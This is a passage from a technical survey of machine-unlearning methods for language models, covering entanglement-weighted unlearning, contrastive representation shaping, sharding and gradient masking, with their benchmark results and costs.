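An unlearning method can also unlearn some examples less than others. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*, start from the point that a retrained model would still answer a question well if a paraphrase of it stayed in the training data, so such a question needs little unlearning. The two-example linear model leads to the same conclusion, because the edit that matches retraining gets smaller as overlap rises.

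For each example to be forgotten, the method calculates the cosine similarity between the example's average activations and the average for the whole retain set. The raw weight is $e^{-\text{similarity}}$, so a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.41 and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.90. The method then rescales the weights to add up to 1, so examples less like the retain set are unlearned more strongly. Another term compares each example's activations with those from the previous step to keep the change gradual.

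The method also needs a stopping point. Liu and colleagues give a second language model examples of how a model answers questions about authors it has never trained on, and use it to generate similar answers to the questions to be forgotten. For example, the true answer to one question gives an author's genre as French literature, and the invented answer gives it as science fiction. A penalty then discourages further unlearning once the true answer has become less likely than the invented one.

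The paper's account of the method is inconsistent. According to the abstract, entangled examples get more unlearning effort, but the algorithm gives them less. The algorithm also applies the penalty while the true answer is still the more likely one, the reverse of what the text describes. Anyone repeating the work would have to check the code.

The best results came from adding the method to negative preference optimisation combined with training on the retain set. The table shows results for removing 5% of the fictitious authors in TOFU from Llama 2, and for the two collections in the MUSE benchmark, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Forget quality is 1 when the model's answers match those of a retrained model.

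| Test | Without the additions | With them | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU: forget quality | 0.00008 | 0.96 | 1 |
| TOFU: overlap with correct wording on retained questions | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| MUSE News: retained knowledge | 37.5 | 46.5 | 55.0 |
| MUSE Books: retained knowledge | 43.9 | 38.8 | 74.5 |

Results on TOFU improved greatly, but retained knowledge fell on the Harry Potter task. The gains depended on the base method. With plain gradient ascent, forget quality on the same TOFU task stayed at about 0.00001. With gradient ascent plus training on the retain set, retained knowledge on MUSE News fell from 22.4 to zero.

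Testing the parts separately suggests that the entanglement weights do not protect retained data. On their own, they brought the loss on forgotten examples closer to the retrained model's but increased the loss on retained ones. The penalty based on invented answers reduced the loss on retained examples but did little to improve forgetting. The weights may fail partly because they compare each forgotten example with a single average of all the retained ones. A forgotten question with one close paraphrase among thousands of retained questions need not be close to that average, so the method could still push strongly to forget it.

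The additions cost little. Unlearning took 288 seconds, compared with 267 without them and 5,240 for retraining.

### Moving the forget set's activations away

If mixed representations make unlearning harder, separating them before or during unlearning should help. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, add a term to the loss that does this. For every forgotten example, they take the final-layer activations for the text and for a paraphrase, with some units randomly switched off in each. Write $z_f$ and $z_f^+$ for these two vectors, $z_r$ for the activations on a retained example, and $s$ for cosine similarity. The term for each combination is

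$$-2\tau\,\log\sigma\left(\frac{s(z_f, z_f^+) - s(z_f, z_r)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ controls how much the size of the difference matters. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and the forgotten text has a similarity of 0.9 both to its paraphrase and to a retained text. The term is then about 0.14. If the similarity to the retained text falls to 0.6, the term drops to about 0.01. Training therefore pulls the two versions of the forgotten text together and pushes them away from retained text.

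Tang and Khanna added this term to five unlearning methods on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, and it raised the methods' overall scores in all 25 comparisons. Entanglement fell most, by 88% (from 92.2 to 11.1), when they added the term to SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimisation, on MUSE News. SimNPO's overall score there rose from 0.46 to 0.57. On the Harry Potter task, SimNPO had already separated the two sets almost completely without the term, and adding it raised the score only from 0.74 to 0.75. We would expect this difference if the benefit came from separating the sets.

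However, the overall score does not penalize a model for forgetting too much, because it measures progress from the original model towards the retrained one and does not count anything beyond that point. A separate privacy measure has an ideal value of 0, with negative values for too little forgetting and positive values for too much. For SimNPO on MUSE News, this measure went from −90.6 to +88.7, about as far from 0 as before, but on the smaller of two models tested on TOFU, it improved from −62.0 to −3.7.

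#### Does separation itself help?

Adding the new term during unlearning leaves it unclear whether separation helps or whether the extra training signal does. To find out, Tang and Khanna first trained a model for five passes with the new term and the retain set, but no instruction to forget. They then removed the term and ran an ordinary unlearning method for ten passes. They compared this with running the same method for ten passes, and for fifteen to match the total amount of training. These are the overall scores on TOFU with a three-billion-weight Llama model:

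| Method | 10 passes | 15 passes | 5 passes of shaping, then 10 of unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.771 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.648 | 0.654 | 0.704 |

Shaping helped even after allowing for the extra training, which accounts for more than half of SimNPO's gain but very little of the other method's. However, shaping also did part of the forgetting before any unlearning method ran. It cut a measure of how readily the model completes the text it is meant to forget from 0.890 to 0.434. A fairer comparison would start from a model that had forgotten just as much without having its representations separated.

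Using more retained examples, or choosing the ones most similar to the forgotten text, made little difference. Pushing the forgotten text away from one retained example at a time scored 0.803, compared with 0.807 for 32. If the benefit came from separating the forgotten text from particular neighbours, the most similar examples should have helped most. The method may instead work by moving the forgotten text away from retained text in general.

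Separation could also make forgotten content easier to find, so Tang and Khanna tried to restore that content by training the models on 40 of the forgotten examples. After 32 steps, plain SimNPO had recovered 53% of what it had lost. The new term slowed recovery for two of the three methods but didn't prevent it. The term also helped preserve retained knowledge when unlearning requests came one after another. Over four requests on MUSE News, SimNPO lost 37.1% of that knowledge without the term and 3.0% with it, although later requests removed less than earlier ones.

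The term increases the running time by 34% to 49%. It also makes the model less like a retrained one in one respect, since a retrained model would probably place a forgotten example close to its near-copies in the retain set. Tang and Khanna accept this and argue that the representations need not stay close to a retrained model's. Their method is therefore better for removing a whole topic than for removing one person's examples.

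### Keeping data apart from the start

The remaining remedies change the original training. In sharding, a company divides its training data into separate shards, trains a model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. To delete an example, it retrains only the model whose shard contained it. This achieves exact unlearning, so the company doesn't have to push any model away from the deleted example, which could worsen its answers on similar examples. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues developed this approach in a 2021 paper on a system called SISA.

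The savings shrink as requests accumulate. If $k$ examples are spread at random over $S$ shards, the expected share of models to retrain is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^k.$$

With 20 shards, one request affects 5% of the models, five requests affect about 23%, and sixty affect about 95%.

Sharding does not remove the information that similar examples carry about deleted data. If a cat owner's twenty photographs are scattered over many shards and five are deleted, the models can still learn what the cat looks like from the other fifteen. If all twenty were in one shard, deleting them together would require retraining only one model. But only that model, out of 20, would have trained on the cat, and the others could outvote it. The same applies to anything rare, which helps explain why splitting the data can reduce accuracy, a risk Zhao and colleagues also mention.

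Selective gradient masking keeps data apart within a single model by training a reserved part of it on one topic. Developers can then delete that part. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing biology from models trained on Wikipedia and one language from models trained on artificial bilingual stories. When some of the topic labels were wrong, deletion gave a better balance between forgetting and retained performance than filtering the labelled text out of the training data. After filtering, unlabelled biology text can still affect the whole model, whereas masking tends to draw it into the reserved weights. Restoring the deleted knowledge also took seven times as many steps of further training as it did after the unlearning method RMU.

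If the reserved weights have absorbed unlabelled text, deleting them may also remove some knowledge of related topics that should stay, such as medicine. Developers could instead keep those weights and unlearn biology later, which did less damage in the masked models that Wybitul and colleagues tested.

Masking requires developers to choose the topic and label the text before training. They can do this for dangerous biology, but not for an unforeseen request from one person. A discrete bottleneck and training text with one fact per sentence also have to be in place before training. Developers can prune after someone asks for a deletion, but it is less clear that pruning reduces overlap.

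### What each remedy requires

In the table, "traces" means information about the deleted examples that remains in the model, and "damage" means harm to retained data.

| Remedy | What it needs in advance | Cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting by memorisation (RUM) | Memorisation scores or a substitute, and a suitable method for each group | Up to one unlearning run per group | Mainly traces of memorised examples |
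| Deleting similar examples | A measure of similarity and a cut-off | Loss of other people's data, and retraining in the image tests | Traces |
| Choosing weights that neighbours use less | The forget set and a sample of the retain set | Almost no extra time | Damage |
| Neighbourhood sampling | A retain set that includes the vulnerable examples | One pass over the retain set | Damage, possibly with stronger traces |
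| Pushing less on entangled examples | The average retained activations, and examples of how an untrained model answers | About 8% more time | Both, with mixed results |
| Separating activations | Samples of both sets, and ideally paraphrases | 34% to 49% more time | Both, with a risk of forgetting too much |
| Sharding | A division of the data before training | Possible loss of accuracy, and retraining of every affected model | Damage, but not traces in similar examples |
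| Masking and deleting part of the model | The topic and labelled text before training | A special training run, and possible loss of related knowledge | Both, for the chosen topic only |
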